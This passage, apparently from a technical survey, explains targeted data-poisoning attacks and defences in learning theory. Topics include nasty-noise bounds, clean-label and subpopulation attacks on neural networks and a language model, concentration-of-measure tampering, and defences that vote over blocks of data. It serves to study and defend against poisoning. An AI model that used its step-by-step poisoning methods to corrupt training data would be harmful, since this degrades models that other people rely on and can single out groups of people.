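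In a random sample, each product's number of reviews would vary, typically by about nine in either direction. An adversary might then barely manage to overturn the three products with the fewest reviews, for an average error of 0.24 percent. The sampling error added to the 2η limit allows for such cases.

Most sellers can't replace other people's reviews, but they can add new ones. An adversary who can only add needs 81 false reviews to outvote 80 true ones. With a budget of 100, it can overturn one product, so the average error falls to 0.08 percent. The targeted risk is still 4 percent, because 100 added reviews are enough for any one of the fifty products. Taking away the power to replace reviews has halved the average error without protecting a single product. (In a random sample, about one of the fifty products would have 100 or more true reviews and so be safe from this adversary.)

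Extra data helps only if the adversary's share of it falls. With a million reviews and a budget of 1,000, all the percentages stay the same. If the budget is 100 instead, neither kind of adversary can overturn the result for any small product, because each has about 800 reviews.

### How much of the risk is unavoidable

Most of this would happen with any learner, not only the majority vote. With a budget of 100, the adversary can replace all 80 reviews of a small product with negative ones, whether the product is good or bad. The learner then has no information about that product. If a fair coin had decided whether the product was good, any learner would be wrong at least half the time. No learner can therefore guarantee a targeted risk below 2 percent in this example.

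Hanneke and colleagues turned this kind of argument into a theorem about every non-trivial hypothesis class. A class is non-trivial if two of its rules agree on one instance and disagree on another, which is true of any class with at least three rules. For every such class and every budget η, there is a realizable distribution on which every learner has

$$\text{targeted risk}\ \ge\ \min\left\{\frac{\eta d}{32},\ \frac{1}{100}\right\}$$

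for all sample sizes n ≥ 1/η. The proof for d ≥ 2 goes as follows.

1. Take d instances that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. Give all but one of them probability η/2 each, and give the last one the remaining probability. Toss a fair coin for each true label. Whatever the outcome, some rule in the class fits it.
2. The test instance x is one of the d − 1 rare ones with probability η(d − 1)/2. A rare instance appears ηn/2 times in the sample on average, so by Markov's inequality it appears at most ηn times with probability at least ½. With probability at least η(d − 1)/4, therefore, x is rare and the adversary can afford to change every copy of it.
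3. The adversary can now label all copies of x 0, or all of them 1. If the learner's prediction follows these labels, one of the two versions makes it wrong. If the learner predicts the same label in both cases, it is wrong half the time, because nothing else in the sample depends on the true label of x.
4. A learner with hidden random bits can hedge, for example by predicting 1 with probability 0.6. Even so, in at least half the cases, one of the two versions gives it a probability of error of at least ½.

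Multiplying the three factors gives η(d − 1)/4 × ½ × ½ = η(d − 1)/16, which is at least ηd/32. This is an average over the coin tosses, so some fixed choice of true labels is at least as bad. The cap of 1/100 is needed because the rare instances' probabilities can't add up to more than 1. When ηd is large, the adversary uses only part of its budget and still achieves a targeted risk of 1 percent. If d = 1, the same proof works with one common and one rare instance.

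The factor d comes from concentrating the budget. Chornomaz and colleagues explain it with d coins, each with about n/d of the recorded tosses. An adversary who may change a fraction η of all tosses can change a fraction ηd of one coin's tosses if it concentrates all of these changes on that coin. In the review example, a budget of 0.1 percent of all reviews equals 125 percent of the reviews for one small product. Under nasty noise, the adversary has to spread the same budget over every product it wants to overturn, so the number of products does not affect the average error.

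For a class with d = 1,000, such as linear separators for data with about a thousand features, a learner with enough data can keep its average error below about 0.02 percent if the adversary corrupts one example in 10,000. But on some distributions, every learner has a targeted risk of at least 0.31 percent at that corruption rate, about 16 times as much. Randomized predictions lower the limit for average error to 3η/2, as Blanc showed, but they can't remove the factor d from the targeted risk.

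With the constant 1/32, the formula exceeds 2η only when d is above 64, so it doesn't prove a gap for simple classes. But Hanneke and colleagues didn't try to find the best constant, and the true risk can be much higher. The review example has 51 products whose labels can be anything, so d = 51, and the formula gives only 0.16 percent, while the direct argument gave 2 percent. The dependence on η and d is still correct, because a learner that splits the data and takes a vote keeps its targeted risk within a constant factor of ηd on every realizable distribution.

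### Learners that are too accurate on clean data

For a class of low VC dimension, ηd is small, but this is the rate of a learner built to resist targeted attacks. Ordinary learners can do far worse on the same class, for example on intervals, where d = 2. Suppose the instances are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true rule is the interval from 2 to 3, so every instance has the label 0. The learner picks the interval that disagrees with the fewest of its 10,000 examples. The adversary, with a budget of 100, chooses any target x and reverses the labels of the 100 or so examples in an interval of length 0.01 around it. This short interval now fits the corrupted sample perfectly, so the learner picks it and gives x the label 1.

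The resulting classifier is wrong on only 1 percent of instances, but the adversary can choose any x and corrupt the sample so that x is one of them. The targeted risk is essentially 100 percent, although the average error under nasty noise never rises much above 2 percent. The adversary needs dozens of different corrupted samples to cover every instance, whereas two were enough for thresholds.

Gao and colleagues proved that the same thing happens to every accurate learner of half-spaces, proper or improper. A half-space classifier here is a linear separator whose plane passes through the origin. Their distribution lies in three-dimensional space, whatever the budget, and consists of two circles of equal size. One lies at height 1 and has only positive labels, and the other lies at height −1 and has only negative labels. A horizontal plane through the origin separates them perfectly. With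 a budget of a fraction β of the examples, the adversary attacks a target on the upper circle like this:

- It takes an arc around the target that has probability β/3.
- It also takes the mirror image of that arc through the origin, which lies on the lower circle.
- It reverses all labels in both arcs, about 2βn/3 in total, which is within the budget with high probability.

The attack reverses the mirror arc as well so that some tilted plane fits the corrupted data perfectly. A tilted plane that puts an arc of the upper circle on its negative side also puts the opposite arc of the lower circle on its positive side. With both arcs reversed, the data look like clean data from a different half-space. A learner that is accurate on all clean half-space data must therefore be accurate on these data too, so it must give the target the wrong label.

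An improper learner might make an exception for the exact middle of an arc, so the adversary places the arc at random, and the target can be anywhere in it. Take β = 0.1 percent and a learner with enough examples to bring its error on any clean half-space data below 0.0017 percent, with 95 percent confidence. This learner can treat only about 5 percent of the arc as an exception. Allowing another 5 percent for samples on which the error bound fails, the adversary succeeds against about 90 percent of targets. With more data the learner becomes more accurate, and the adversary's success rate approaches 100 percent. Gao and colleagues contrast this with untargeted noise at the same rate, under which a learner can keep its error on the order of 0.1 percent.

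A targeted risk close to 100 percent is compatible with the rate of ηd, even though the VC dimension of this class is only 3, because the two results concern different learners. Gao and colleagues' theorem applies to PAC learners, whose error on clean data goes to zero as the sample grows. The voting learner that achieves ηd doesn't have this property when η is fixed. It trains its voters on separate pieces of about 1/(7η) examples each. More data adds pieces but doesn't make them larger, so the learner's error on clean data may never fall below the order of ηd. For η = 0.1 percent, a piece has about 143 examples. The two arcs together have a probability of less than 0.07 percent, so more than nine in ten voters train on pieces with no reversed labels.

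No learner for half-spaces can therefore both reach perfect accuracy on clean data and resist a targeted adversary who controls a fixed share of the data. Gao and colleagues conclude from the same proof that any learner that resists has an error of at least the order of η. This conflict doesn't arise with untargeted noise, because the fewest-disagreements learner reaches the best deterministic error under nasty noise and still becomes perfect when the data are clean. It also runs without η as an input, whereas the voting learner needs η to set the size of the pieces. The conflict also disappears if the adversary's share of the data shrinks to zero as the sample grows, because the pieces can then grow too.

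### When the distribution is kinder

The two circles are an artificial distribution, and half-spaces are less vulnerable when the instances are spread evenly over a sphere. Rotating the true plane by an angle θ changes the labels in two wedges with a total probability of θ/π. A nasty adversary with budget η can make the fewest-disagreements learner err on about 2η of the sphere, which corresponds to an angle of 2πη. A targeted adversary can choose the direction of the rotation based on the target. The wedges for all directions form a belt around the true plane, and the adversary can make the learner misclassify any chosen instance in that belt.

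In high dimensions, most of a sphere's surface lies close to any given plane through its centre, so even a narrow belt contains a large share of the instances. For half-spaces of this kind, d is both the VC dimension and the number of dimensions. Gao and colleagues calculate that an instance falls in the belt with probability below about 5√d·η. With d = 100 and η = 0.1 percent, the average error is at most about 0.2 percent, but up to 5 percent of instances may be attackable. Balcan and colleagues use a similar bound to show that with d = 9 and 1 percent of a large dataset corrupted, over 80 percent of instances are not attackable.

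Gao and colleagues describe an attack that shows the factor √d is real. It rotates the true plane until it passes through the target, rotates it by the same angle again, and reverses all labels between the plane's original and final positions. This puts the target in the middle of a wedge of reversed labels. A half-space classifier that labels the target correctly has to contradict about half of the labels in the wedge, so an accurate proper learner won't choose it. With a budget of 20/√d, which is 2 percent of the data in a million dimensions, the attack works on at least 99 percent of instances once the sample is large enough.

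### An adversary who knows only the group

Many attackers know something about the test instances they want to affect, but not exactly which ones will appear. For example, a seller may want to harm all products of a certain type, including ones that are not yet on the market. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) introduced an attack for this case. The adversary picks a group of similar instances and tries to raise the error on new members of the group without affecting other instances. This is a targeted attack if the group contains a single instance, and an attack on average error if it contains every instance. *Fragile Giants* (2024) also places subpopulation attacks between these two extremes.

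In the review example, the damage grows with the adversary's knowledge. Suppose the fifty small products are divided into groups, and the adversary learns the test product's group, but not the product itself, before it corrupts the data. With groups of ten, it can overturn two of the ten products, so it succeeds in a fifth of the cases where the test product is small. The table gives the probability that a random test instance gets the wrong label.

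| What the adversary knows | Replacing 100 reviews | Adding 100 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the test product | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Its group of ten | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Its group of two | 4% | 2% |
| The product itself | 4% | 4% |

An adversary who can replace reviews gains nothing by narrowing a pair down to one product, because it can afford to overturn both.

Jagielski and colleagues tested the attack on neural networks, with an adversary who could add examples but didn't know the training set. The adversary had separate data from the same distribution and divided them into 100 clusters of similar items, judging similarity by a neural network's internal representation of the data. It then added members of one cluster to the training set with a wrong label. In one experiment, the training set was 25,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. Adding about 180 mislabelled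 images, or 0.7 percent, raised the error on new images from the chosen cluster by 62 percentage points, averaged over the five clusters that suffered most. Outside the cluster, the error rose by only 1.3 points. Overall accuracy fell by about two points.

These are the worst five of 100 clusters, picked after the damage was known, so they don't represent a typical group. The attack also depended on knowing the type of network. When the adversary formed its clusters with a different type, the damage in the worst clusters fell to about 16 points. Film reviews were harder to attack. When most of a language model's layers were frozen during training, adding twice as many false reviews as the cluster had true ones raised the error in the five worst clusters tested by only 6 points. When all the layers could change, the error rose by 30 points.

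An attacker can define groups by people's attributes instead of using a clustering program. Jagielski and colleagues attacked groups defined by education, race and gender in census data that a network used to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The network's accuracy for Black women whose education ended with high school fell from 91.4 to 76.7 percent.

They also proved a limit on defence that resembles the count of added reviews. Suppose n training examples fall into k separate groups, and the learner decides each group's label from that group's examples alone. The smallest group has at most n/k examples. If the adversary adds a copy of each with the opposite label, the learner cannot distinguish the true labels from the false ones, so at most n/k added examples are enough to defeat it on that group. More diverse data have a larger k, so the attack needs fewer examples.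 Nearest-neighbour methods, which copy the labels of the most similar training examples, make such local decisions. Neural networks may do so only in part. In the experiments, no group's accuracy fell to zero, even when false examples outnumbered true ones two to one.

Defences designed to preserve overall accuracy gave uneven protection. Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM, which repeatedly removes the training examples that the model fits worst, on a network that classified faces by gender. TRIM completely reversed a 48-point rise in error for one group, but for another group the attack raised error by 24 points without TRIM and 26 points with it. The impossibility proof covers only defences that run without human help, and Jagielski and colleagues suggest that a diverse, carefully annotated test set could reveal an attack in progress. Building one would require the defender to know in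 advance which groups an attacker might choose.

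## Attacks that add only correctly labelled examples

The attacks described so far rely on false labels, which a careful annotator could find. In a "clean-label" attack, the adversary can only add examples, and every label in the training data is true. Ali Shafahi and colleagues introduced these attacks in 2018, in work on neural networks. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) gives the example of a company or political party that wants a language model to associate it with positive opinions, and feeds the model favourable articles that contain no outright lies. Even an expert would find such examples hard to spot.

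Blum and colleagues analysed a powerful version of this attack, in which the adversary knows the true rule, the training set and the test instance, and may add any number of correctly labelled examples. They kept to the realizable setting, because in the agnostic setting it is unclear which labels count as correct. The attack gives the learner more true information and can do little harm to average error, but it can still make the learner get a chosen instance wrong.

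### Average error when every label is true

If a learner outputs a rule from the class that makes no mistakes on its training set, that rule makes no mistakes on the n clean examples, whatever correctly labelled examples the adversary adds. The VC theorem limits the error of all such rules at once, so the average error stays of order (d/n)·log(n/d), where d is the VC dimension of the class. Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty proved this in *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (2026) for an adversary who sees the clean sample first and may add any number of examples.

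On clean data, the best possible average error is of order d/n, without a logarithmic factor. Larsen and colleagues showed that the known learners that achieve this rate can lose it under attack. Several of them take a majority vote of rules fitted to large parts of the data. A constant number of added examples can push their error back up to order (d/n)·log(n/d).

The one-inclusion graph algorithm does much worse. It takes the n training instances and the test instance together and chooses its predictions so that, if each of the n + 1 instances were left unlabelled in turn, it would mislabel at most d of them. On clean data, the test instance is no more likely than any other to be among those d, so the average error is at most d/(n + 1). Added examples remove this symmetry. Suppose the instances come in 2n pairs of twins, each rule labels one pair 1 and everything else 0, and the class also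 contains the true rule, which labels everything 0. D can draw only one particular twin of each pair. The adversary adds the missing twin of every instance in the sample. Any rule that mislabels a training instance now mislabels its twin too, but the algorithm only compares labellings that differ on a single instance. The test instance is the only one on which such a difference is still possible, so the algorithm's one permitted mistake can fall there. If it breaks ties at random, its average error is at least 25 percent, although the class has VC dimension 1.

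The algorithm would keep its guarantee if the adversary had to choose the additions before seeing the sample. It is an open question whether any learner can achieve d/n for every class against an adversary who sees the sample first.

### Two ways to learn an interval

Blum and colleagues use intervals between 0 and 1 to show how much the choice of learner can matter. Suppose the instances are spread evenly and the true rule is the empty interval, so every label is 0. The n training examples divide the line into n + 1 gaps. The empty interval fits the sample perfectly, and so does any open interval inside a gap.

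One learner outputs the longest open interval that fits the sample, so it assigns the label 1 to the longest gap between examples. To attack an instance x in another gap, the adversary adds examples with the true label 0 to all the longer gaps until every piece is shorter than the gap around x. The learner then picks the gap around x and labels x as 1. This works for every instance that is not in the sample, so the targeted risk is 100 percent.

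The average error stays tiny. With 1,000 examples, the longest gap covers about 0.75 percent of the line on average, and adding examples can only shorten it. The attack therefore lowers the learner's average error or leaves it unchanged, while making the learner wrong about whichever instance the adversary has chosen. For half of all test instances, about 230 added examples are enough.

Another learner outputs the shortest closed interval that contains all the examples labelled 1, or the empty interval if there are none. In this example it never errs. If the true interval is not empty, the learner's interval lies inside it, so the learner errs only on instances between the outermost positive examples and the true endpoints. Adding correctly labelled examples can extend the learner's interval but never shrink it. The attackable instances are therefore exactly those the learner already gets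 wrong without an attack, and their probability is of order 1/n, up to logarithmic factors.

Both learners output rules that fit the data perfectly, and the VC theorem gives both the same guarantee on average error, but they choose differently among the rules that fit. Such a learner can err only where these rules disagree (the region of disagreement), because the true rule is one of them. For intervals and a sample of zeros, that region contains every instance outside the sample, so the learner's preference determines the labels there. The preference for long intervals depends on comparisons between distant gaps, so the adversary can change the label of x by adding examples far away from it. With the preference for short intervals, an instance gets the label 1 only if there are positive examples on both sides of it (or at the instance itself), and adding correctly labelled examples cannot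 remove that evidence.

### Classes with a safe learner

For some classes the choice of learner hardly matters. The threshold rules of the previous section leave little room for disagreement, since the rules that fit a sample differ only between the highest example labelled 0 and the lowest example labelled 1. The *star number* generalizes this. It is the largest number s for which there are s instances, a central rule and s other rules, such that each of the other rules differs from the central one on exactly one of the s instances, a different one each time. Thresholds have star number 2. Intervals have an infinite star number, because one can take the empty interval as the central rule and surround each of any number of instances with its own short interval. If s is finite, the region of disagreement has probability at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ, once

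$$n\ \ge\ \frac{21s+16\ln(3/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

Every learner that outputs a fitting rule from the class then has a targeted risk of at most ε.

Intervals show that a finite star number isn't necessary. Like axis-parallel rectangles, they form an intersection-closed class, which means that for any two rules in the class, some rule in the class labels 1 exactly the instances that both label 1. The safe learner for such a class labels an instance 1 only if every rule that fits the data does. Its positive predictions are therefore always correct, and adding correctly labelled examples can only create more of them. The sample size is the same as above, with the VC dimension d in place of s.

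Every class of VC dimension 1 is also safe. The learner starts from an arbitrary rule f in the class and orders the instances so that x comes before x′ if every rule that disagrees with f about x′ also disagrees about x. The instances on which the true rule differs from f form a single chain in this order, because if two of them were not comparable, the rules in the class could label that pair in all four ways, and the VC dimension would be at least 2. The learner finds the last training example in the chain that f mislabels, and reverses f's labels up to and including that point. Adding correctly labelled examples can only move the point further along the chain, which corrects more labels. About 2·ln(1/δ)/ε examples are enough for a targeted risk of ε with confidence 1 − δ, or 600 for a risk of 1 percent with 95 percent confidence.

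This learner is improper, which is sometimes necessary. Suppose that each rule assigns the label 1 to exactly one of 1,001 instances, and that D is uniform over the 1,000 instances whose true label is 0. To attack an instance x that is not among the 500 training examples, the adversary adds every instance except x and the one true positive, all labelled 0. A proper learner that fits the data must then assign the label 1 to either x or the true positive, and the data don't show which is correct. Blum and colleagues proved that for some choice of the true rule, a proper learner's targeted risk is at least 25 percent. An improper learner can avoid this risk by labelling every instance 0.

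Learners that resist these attacks are also unusually accurate. If a deterministic learner's targeted risk goes to zero as n grows, it falls in proportion to 1/n, even if the proof that it goes to zero gives a slower rate. This is because more clean examples can never make a new instance attackable, since the adversary could have added those examples itself. Half of the sample leaves some attackable region, and examples from the other half that land in this region shrink it further. Average error never exceeds targeted risk, so it falls at least as fast, without the factor log(n/d) that Larsen and colleagues could not remove in general, though the constant may depend on the class.

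### Linear classifiers

No learner is safe for linear classifiers in two or more dimensions. Blum and colleagues' proof is easiest to picture in three. All instances lie on the surface of a ball of radius 1, and the true plane, at distance ½ from the centre, cuts the surface in a circle. The true rule gives the circle one label, say 1, and everything on the centre's side of the plane the other. D draws instances only from the circle, so all clean examples have the label 1. The adversary attacks an instance x on the circle in two steps:

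1. It turns the circle by 180 degrees around the line through x and the centre of the ball. The resulting fake circle touches the true one at x and nowhere else.
2. It turns every training example in the same way and adds the result with the label 0. These labels are true, because apart from x the fake circle lies entirely on the centre's side of the true plane.

The learner receives two circles that touch at x, with n examples on each, one circle labelled 1 and the other 0. The data look the same whether D drew from the circle labelled 1 and the adversary added the other, or the reverse. The label of x is 1 in one case and 0 in the other, so every learner is wrong about x half the time, however large n is. The average error of a learner that outputs a plane fitting the data still goes to zero as n grows.

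The adversary here supplies half of the training data, so the result does not contradict Gao and colleagues' theorem that classes of finite VC dimension remain learnable if the adversary's share of the data shrinks to zero.

The attack also needs clean instances that lie exactly on the boundary or extremely close to it. A margin rules this out. Suppose that all instances lie in a ball of radius 1 in k-dimensional space, and that clean instances keep a distance of at least γ/2 from the true plane. The learner can cover the space with small balls, none of which contains clean instances of both kinds, and label each small ball according to the examples in it. Distant additions then have no influence. But there can be (2/γ)^k small balls, and each one that matters must contain an example, so the learner needs about

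$$\frac{(2/\gamma)^k}{\varepsilon}\left(k\ln\frac{2}{\gamma}+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

examples. With γ = 1/8 and ten dimensions, (2/γ)^k is already about a trillion.

Some exponential growth in sample size with dimension is unavoidable. For γ = 1/8 and k > 256 dimensions, Blum and colleagues proved that every learner needs more than e^((k−1)/128)/(192ε) examples on some distribution to reach a targeted risk of ε. The small constant in the exponent makes this bound weak in lower dimensions, but in 2,561 dimensions it requires about 250 million examples for a targeted risk of 1 percent. For the same average error on clean data, on the order of k/ε examples, or a few hundred thousand, are enough. The requirements differ because random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost always far apart, so unless the sample is exponentially large, no clean example is close enough to the target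 to determine its label.

A single correctly labelled example can make a support vector machine misclassify the target. This standard method picks the separating plane with the largest distance to the nearest examples. The adversary adds an example just beyond the true plane, where the correct label is 0, and closer to the target than any positive training example. This shifts the learned plane so that the target falls on the wrong side. Keeping the targeted risk below ε against this one addition requires a sample size that grows exponentially with the dimension, even though the support vector machine is an optimal learner for average error.

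The problem is much easier in low dimensions. In two dimensions, a learner that finds the direction of the boundary by binary search needs only log(1/γ)/ε examples, up to smaller logarithmic factors. It is not known how the sample size must depend on γ in higher dimensions.

### When the number of additions is limited

If the adversary can add at most t examples, every class of finite VC dimension d is learnable again. Blum and colleagues' learner divides the data into 10t + 1 blocks, fits a rule to each and takes a majority vote of the rules. It needs on the order of dt/ε examples, up to a logarithmic factor.

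For some classes no learner can do better. The proof uses d separate spheres, each with a true circle whose position and label are random. D gives each circle probability t/(8n), so a circle contains t/8 clean examples on average, and the adversary usually has enough budget to turn all the examples on the target's circle and add the turned copies. Therefore, there is a class of VC dimension 5d for which every learner needs at least 3dt/(64ε) examples.

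Equivalently, the targeted risk is of order dt/n. With t = ηn this is ηd, the same rate as for an adversary who may replace examples and mislabel them. The block-voting learner withstands t additions whether or not their labels are correct, so restricting the adversary to correct labels doesn't improve the worst case among classes of a given VC dimension. The restriction can still help for particular classes. The learner that outputs the shortest closed interval containing every example labelled 1 withstands any number of correctly labelled additions, but if the true interval is empty, one false example at x with the label 1 makes it wrong about x.

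Blum and colleagues proved their impossibility results for linear classifiers using an adversary that adds at most n examples. They conjectured that an adversary who can add any number of examples never has a fundamental advantage over one limited to n.

### Replacing examples with true ones

In other work, the adversary replaces examples with correctly labelled ones instead of adding them. This adversary can remove every copy of a rare instance, as under nasty noise, so the guarantee on average error for learners that fit their data no longer applies.

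The gentlest version is p-tampering, which is malicious noise at rate p without false labels. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, in *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks*, showed that PAC learning survives it in the realizable setting when the adversary has no particular target. An adversary with a target gains something, though not much. If the learner fails on the target with probability μ over the draw of a clean sample, a fast attack raises this probability by at least

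$$\frac{p}{1+p\mu-p}\;\mu(1-\mu)$$

With p = 0.1, for example, it guarantees an increase from 10 percent to about 11 percent.

Letting the adversary choose which examples to replace makes the attack far stronger. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, considered any deterministic learner and any instance x on which it fails with probability μ. By replacing at most

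$$b=\sqrt{n\,\ln\frac{1}{\mu\gamma}}$$

examples with correctly labelled ones, an adversary who sees the whole sample can raise the failure probability to at least 1 − γ. With 10,000 examples, 303 replacements take it from 1 percent to 99 percent. With a million examples it takes about 3,035, which is only 0.3 percent of the data.

The proof rests on concentration of measure, a general fact about long lists of independent random choices. In 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads is usually within about 50 of 5,000 and exceeds 5,116 only about 1 percent of the time. But changing 117 tosses is enough to move a typical sequence with 5,000 heads into that unlikely set. According to a theorem of Michel Talagrand, something similar holds for every set of sequences, however complicated. If a set of sequences of n choices has probability μ, all but a fraction e^(−b²/n)/μ of sequences are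 within b changes of it.

A training sample is also a list of n independent draws. Let F be the set of correctly labelled samples that make the learner misclassify x, and let μ be the probability of drawing a sample in F. At most a fraction e^(−b²/n)/μ of samples are more than b replacements away from F. Setting this bound equal to γ gives b = √(n ln(1/(γμ))). For all but a fraction γ of samples, the adversary can therefore reach F by replacing at most b examples, and the labels remain correct because F contains only correctly labelled samples.

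This proves that suitable replacements exist but not that anyone could find them. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, gave an attack that runs in polynomial time when μ is a constant. Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, extended this to values of μ that shrink polynomially with n, with the number of replacements still within a constant factor of the formula. Their adversary goes through the examples in order without seeing later ones. At each example, it simulates the rest of the sample many times to estimate the probability that the learner will fail on x. It replaces the example if a replacement would raise that probability by more than a certain factor, or if keeping the original would lower it by more than that factor.

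The same theorem applies to any other unwanted outcome, including an average error above some level. If a learner exceeds an error of 1 percent on only one sample in a hundred, about 3√n replacements can make it do so on 99 in a hundred. The resulting classifier is as bad as one trained on an unlucky clean sample, but not necessarily worse. Etesami and colleagues explain that this is why the attack doesn't contradict defences that bound a classifier's average error.

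It also does not determine what share of instances is attackable, because μ is specific to each instance and can vary enormously. A learner with an ordinary error of 0.1 percent might fail on every instance with probability 0.1 percent, which would leave all of them open to an attack with a small multiple of √n replacements. Or it might fail with probability 10 percent on 1 percent of instances and never on the others, in which case the theorem applies only to that 1 percent.

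Suppose that the learner outputs the shortest closed interval containing all the positive examples, the true interval runs from 0.4 to 0.6, and the adversary has a budget of 303 among 10,000 evenly spread examples. The learner fails on an instance inside the interval only if all the positive examples on one side of it are missing. On clean data, the probability of failure is 1 percent or more only within about 0.0005 of an endpoint, which covers about 0.1 percent of instances. By removing up to 303 examples, the adversary can reach instances up to about 0.03 from either endpoint, or 6 percent of instances. It can't reach 0.5, which has about 1,000 positive examples on each side. There, μ is below e^(−1,000), and the formula allows more than 3,000 replacements, far above the budget.

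The √n attacks are therefore consistent with Gao and colleagues' theorem, even though √n shrinks toward zero as a share of n as n grows. A robust learner has to make μ so small on most instances that the logarithm in the formula becomes large. For example, if μ is e^(−10,000) on an instance, the formula gives at least 100,000 replacements out of a million examples, instead of about 3,000.

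## Splitting the data and taking a vote

An adversary with a small budget can corrupt only a small part of the training data. A learner can exploit this by training on one small part chosen at random, or by training on many separate parts and taking a vote among the resulting rules. Gao and colleagues proved that both methods work in the realizable setting when the budget is a vanishing share of the data. Hanneke and colleagues then adapted the vote to a fixed budget η and reduced the targeted risk to order ηd, which is optimal up to a constant factor.

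### Training on a random subsample

The simplest method is to train an ordinary learner on k of the n examples, drawn at random, and discard the rest. If the adversary has corrupted b = ηn examples, the subsample contains a corrupted one with probability at most kb/n. Gao and colleagues choose k = √(n/b), which makes this probability at most √(b/n). With a million examples and 100 corruptions, the learner trains on 100 examples, and all of them are clean at least 99 percent of the time.

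If the adversary's budget b grows more slowly than the sample size n, the subsample grows without limit while its chance of containing a corrupted example falls to zero. Any class learnable from clean data therefore stays learnable against a targeted adversary with such a budget. The method is also proper if the ordinary learner is, because it outputs that learner's rule unchanged.

The square-root rule can need an enormous amount of data, though. Suppose that 1,000 clean examples give the desired accuracy and that the adversary can corrupt b = √n examples. The subsample reaches 1,000 examples only when n/b is a million, which takes a trillion training examples. If the required number is known in advance, the learner can draw 1,000 examples directly. An n/b of 40,000 then keeps the chance of drawing any corrupted example below 2.5 percent, so 1.6 billion training examples are enough. The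 square-root rule has the advantage of not requiring a target accuracy to be set beforehand.

When η is fixed, a larger subsample is more informative but more likely to contain a corrupted example. If the base learner's error after training on k clean examples is at most d/(k + 1), the targeted risk is at most d/(k + 1) + kη. This bound is smallest when k is about √(d/η), where it is about 2√(ηd). For d = 5 and η = 0.001, the learner should draw about 70 examples, which limits its targeted risk to about 14 percent.

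These guarantees assume that the adversary doesn't know which examples the learner will draw. An adversary might know this if, for example, the program always uses the same random seed. It can then make all its replacements within the subsample. With a million examples, the subsample has 100 examples and the adversary can replace 100, so all the data the learner trains on may be false.

Against this stronger adversary, Gao and colleagues use all the data. They split the n examples, of which b may be corrupted, into √(bn) blocks of √(n/b) examples each, train a rule on every block, and take a majority vote. A million examples make 10,000 blocks of 100, and 100 corrupted examples can affect at most 1 percent of the blocks. The learner makes no random choices that the adversary could exploit, and it still tolerates any share of corruption that tends to zero as the sample grows. However, the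 learner is improper. The idea comes from Deep Partition Aggregation, a defence that Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi designed for neural networks.

Cutting the sample in order works only if the examples stay in their places. An adversary who can also reorder the data could replace the last example and put the new one at the front, shifting all the others by one place and changing every block. To prevent this, Gao and colleagues assign examples to blocks with a hash function, which computes a block number from the example's content and a random key. A replacement then affects only the block that loses the old example and the block that receives the new one. Identical copies would otherwise all end up in the same block, so the block number also depends on whether a copy is the first, second or third of its kind. The blocks vary in size, and the learner ignores those that are too small.

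Chornomaz and colleagues showed how to convert any randomized learner into one that has the same guarantee even if the adversary sees its random bits. The converted learner draws one random number r between 0 and 1. For each instance, it calculates the probability that the original learner would predict 1, and predicts 1 if this probability is at least r. If the true label is 1, the adversary's best corruption is the one that makes this probability lowest, whatever r is, so the adversary gains nothing from seeing r. Applied to the subsample method, the conversion also produces a vote, in which every possible subsample has one vote and r replaces the usual threshold of one half.

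### One vote per block

For a fixed η, blocks of √(n/b) examples are too small. If η = 0.001, each has about 32 examples, and the adversary can reach only 3 percent of them. The vote could survive many more corrupted blocks, while each voter would be far more accurate with more data. Hanneke and colleagues therefore use fewer and larger blocks:

1. Cut the sample, in order, into about 7ηn blocks of about 1/(7η) examples.
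2. Train the same base learner on each block.
3. Give every instance the label that most of the resulting rules choose.

With n = 70,000, η = 0.001 and a class with d = 5, such as linear separators in four dimensions, there are 490 blocks of about 143 examples. The adversary can replace 70 examples, so it can alter at most 70 blocks, or one seventh of them. Counting the wrong votes then gives the bound on the targeted risk.

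1. The majority is wrong about an instance x only if at least half of the voters, 245, are wrong about it.
2. At most 70 of these voters trained on corrupted blocks. The other 175 or more trained on clean blocks, so they would also be wrong about x without an attack. They make up at least 5/14 of all voters.
3. On a clean block of 143 examples, the base learner has an error of at most 5/144, or 3.5 percent. This is therefore also the average share of voters who are wrong about a random instance when all the data are clean.
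4. By Markov's inequality, a share that averages 3.5 percent can reach 5/14 on at most 9.7 percent of instances.

The targeted risk is therefore at most 9.7 percent. Step 2 turns a statement about every possible corruption into a statement about clean data alone. The adversary can prepare a different corrupted sample for each x, but this doesn't affect the bound, because x is attackable only if at least 5/14 of the voters would misclassify it even without corruption.

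For general η and d, the base learner's error is at most 7ηd, and the same count gives

$$\text{targeted risk}\ \le\ \frac{14}{5}\cdot 7\eta d\ =\ 19.6\,\eta d$$

Hanneke and colleagues use rounder fractions in their proof and obtain 42ηd, which is 21 percent in the example. Either way, the sample size n does not appear in the bound, so more data helps only if the adversary's share falls. If the data grows to 700,000 examples but the adversary can still replace only 70, η is ten times smaller, each block has about 1,430 examples, and the bound falls to about 1 percent.

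The proof uses the one-inclusion graph algorithm as its base learner, which has error at most d/(m + 1) when trained on m clean examples. This algorithm is weak against added examples, but that doesn't affect the proof, which already counts every voter trained on a corrupted block as wrong and so needs the base learner to be accurate only when its training data is clean.

For linear separators, a support vector machine can replace it and runs much faster. Its plane depends on at most d training examples. Leaving out any other example gives the same plane, which labels that example correctly. If each of m + 1 examples were left out in turn, the machine would therefore mislabel at most d of them, so its error on a new instance is at most d/(m + 1). Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound*, trace this result to 1966. A single well-placed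 example can make a support vector machine misclassify a chosen target, but in a vote of 490 such machines it can change only one vote.

The argument works for any base learner. If a neural network trained on 143 clean examples has an error of 10 percent, a vote of 490 such networks has a targeted risk of at most 28 percent. The running time is roughly the time needed to train the base learner once on each block.

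### How much the bound is worth

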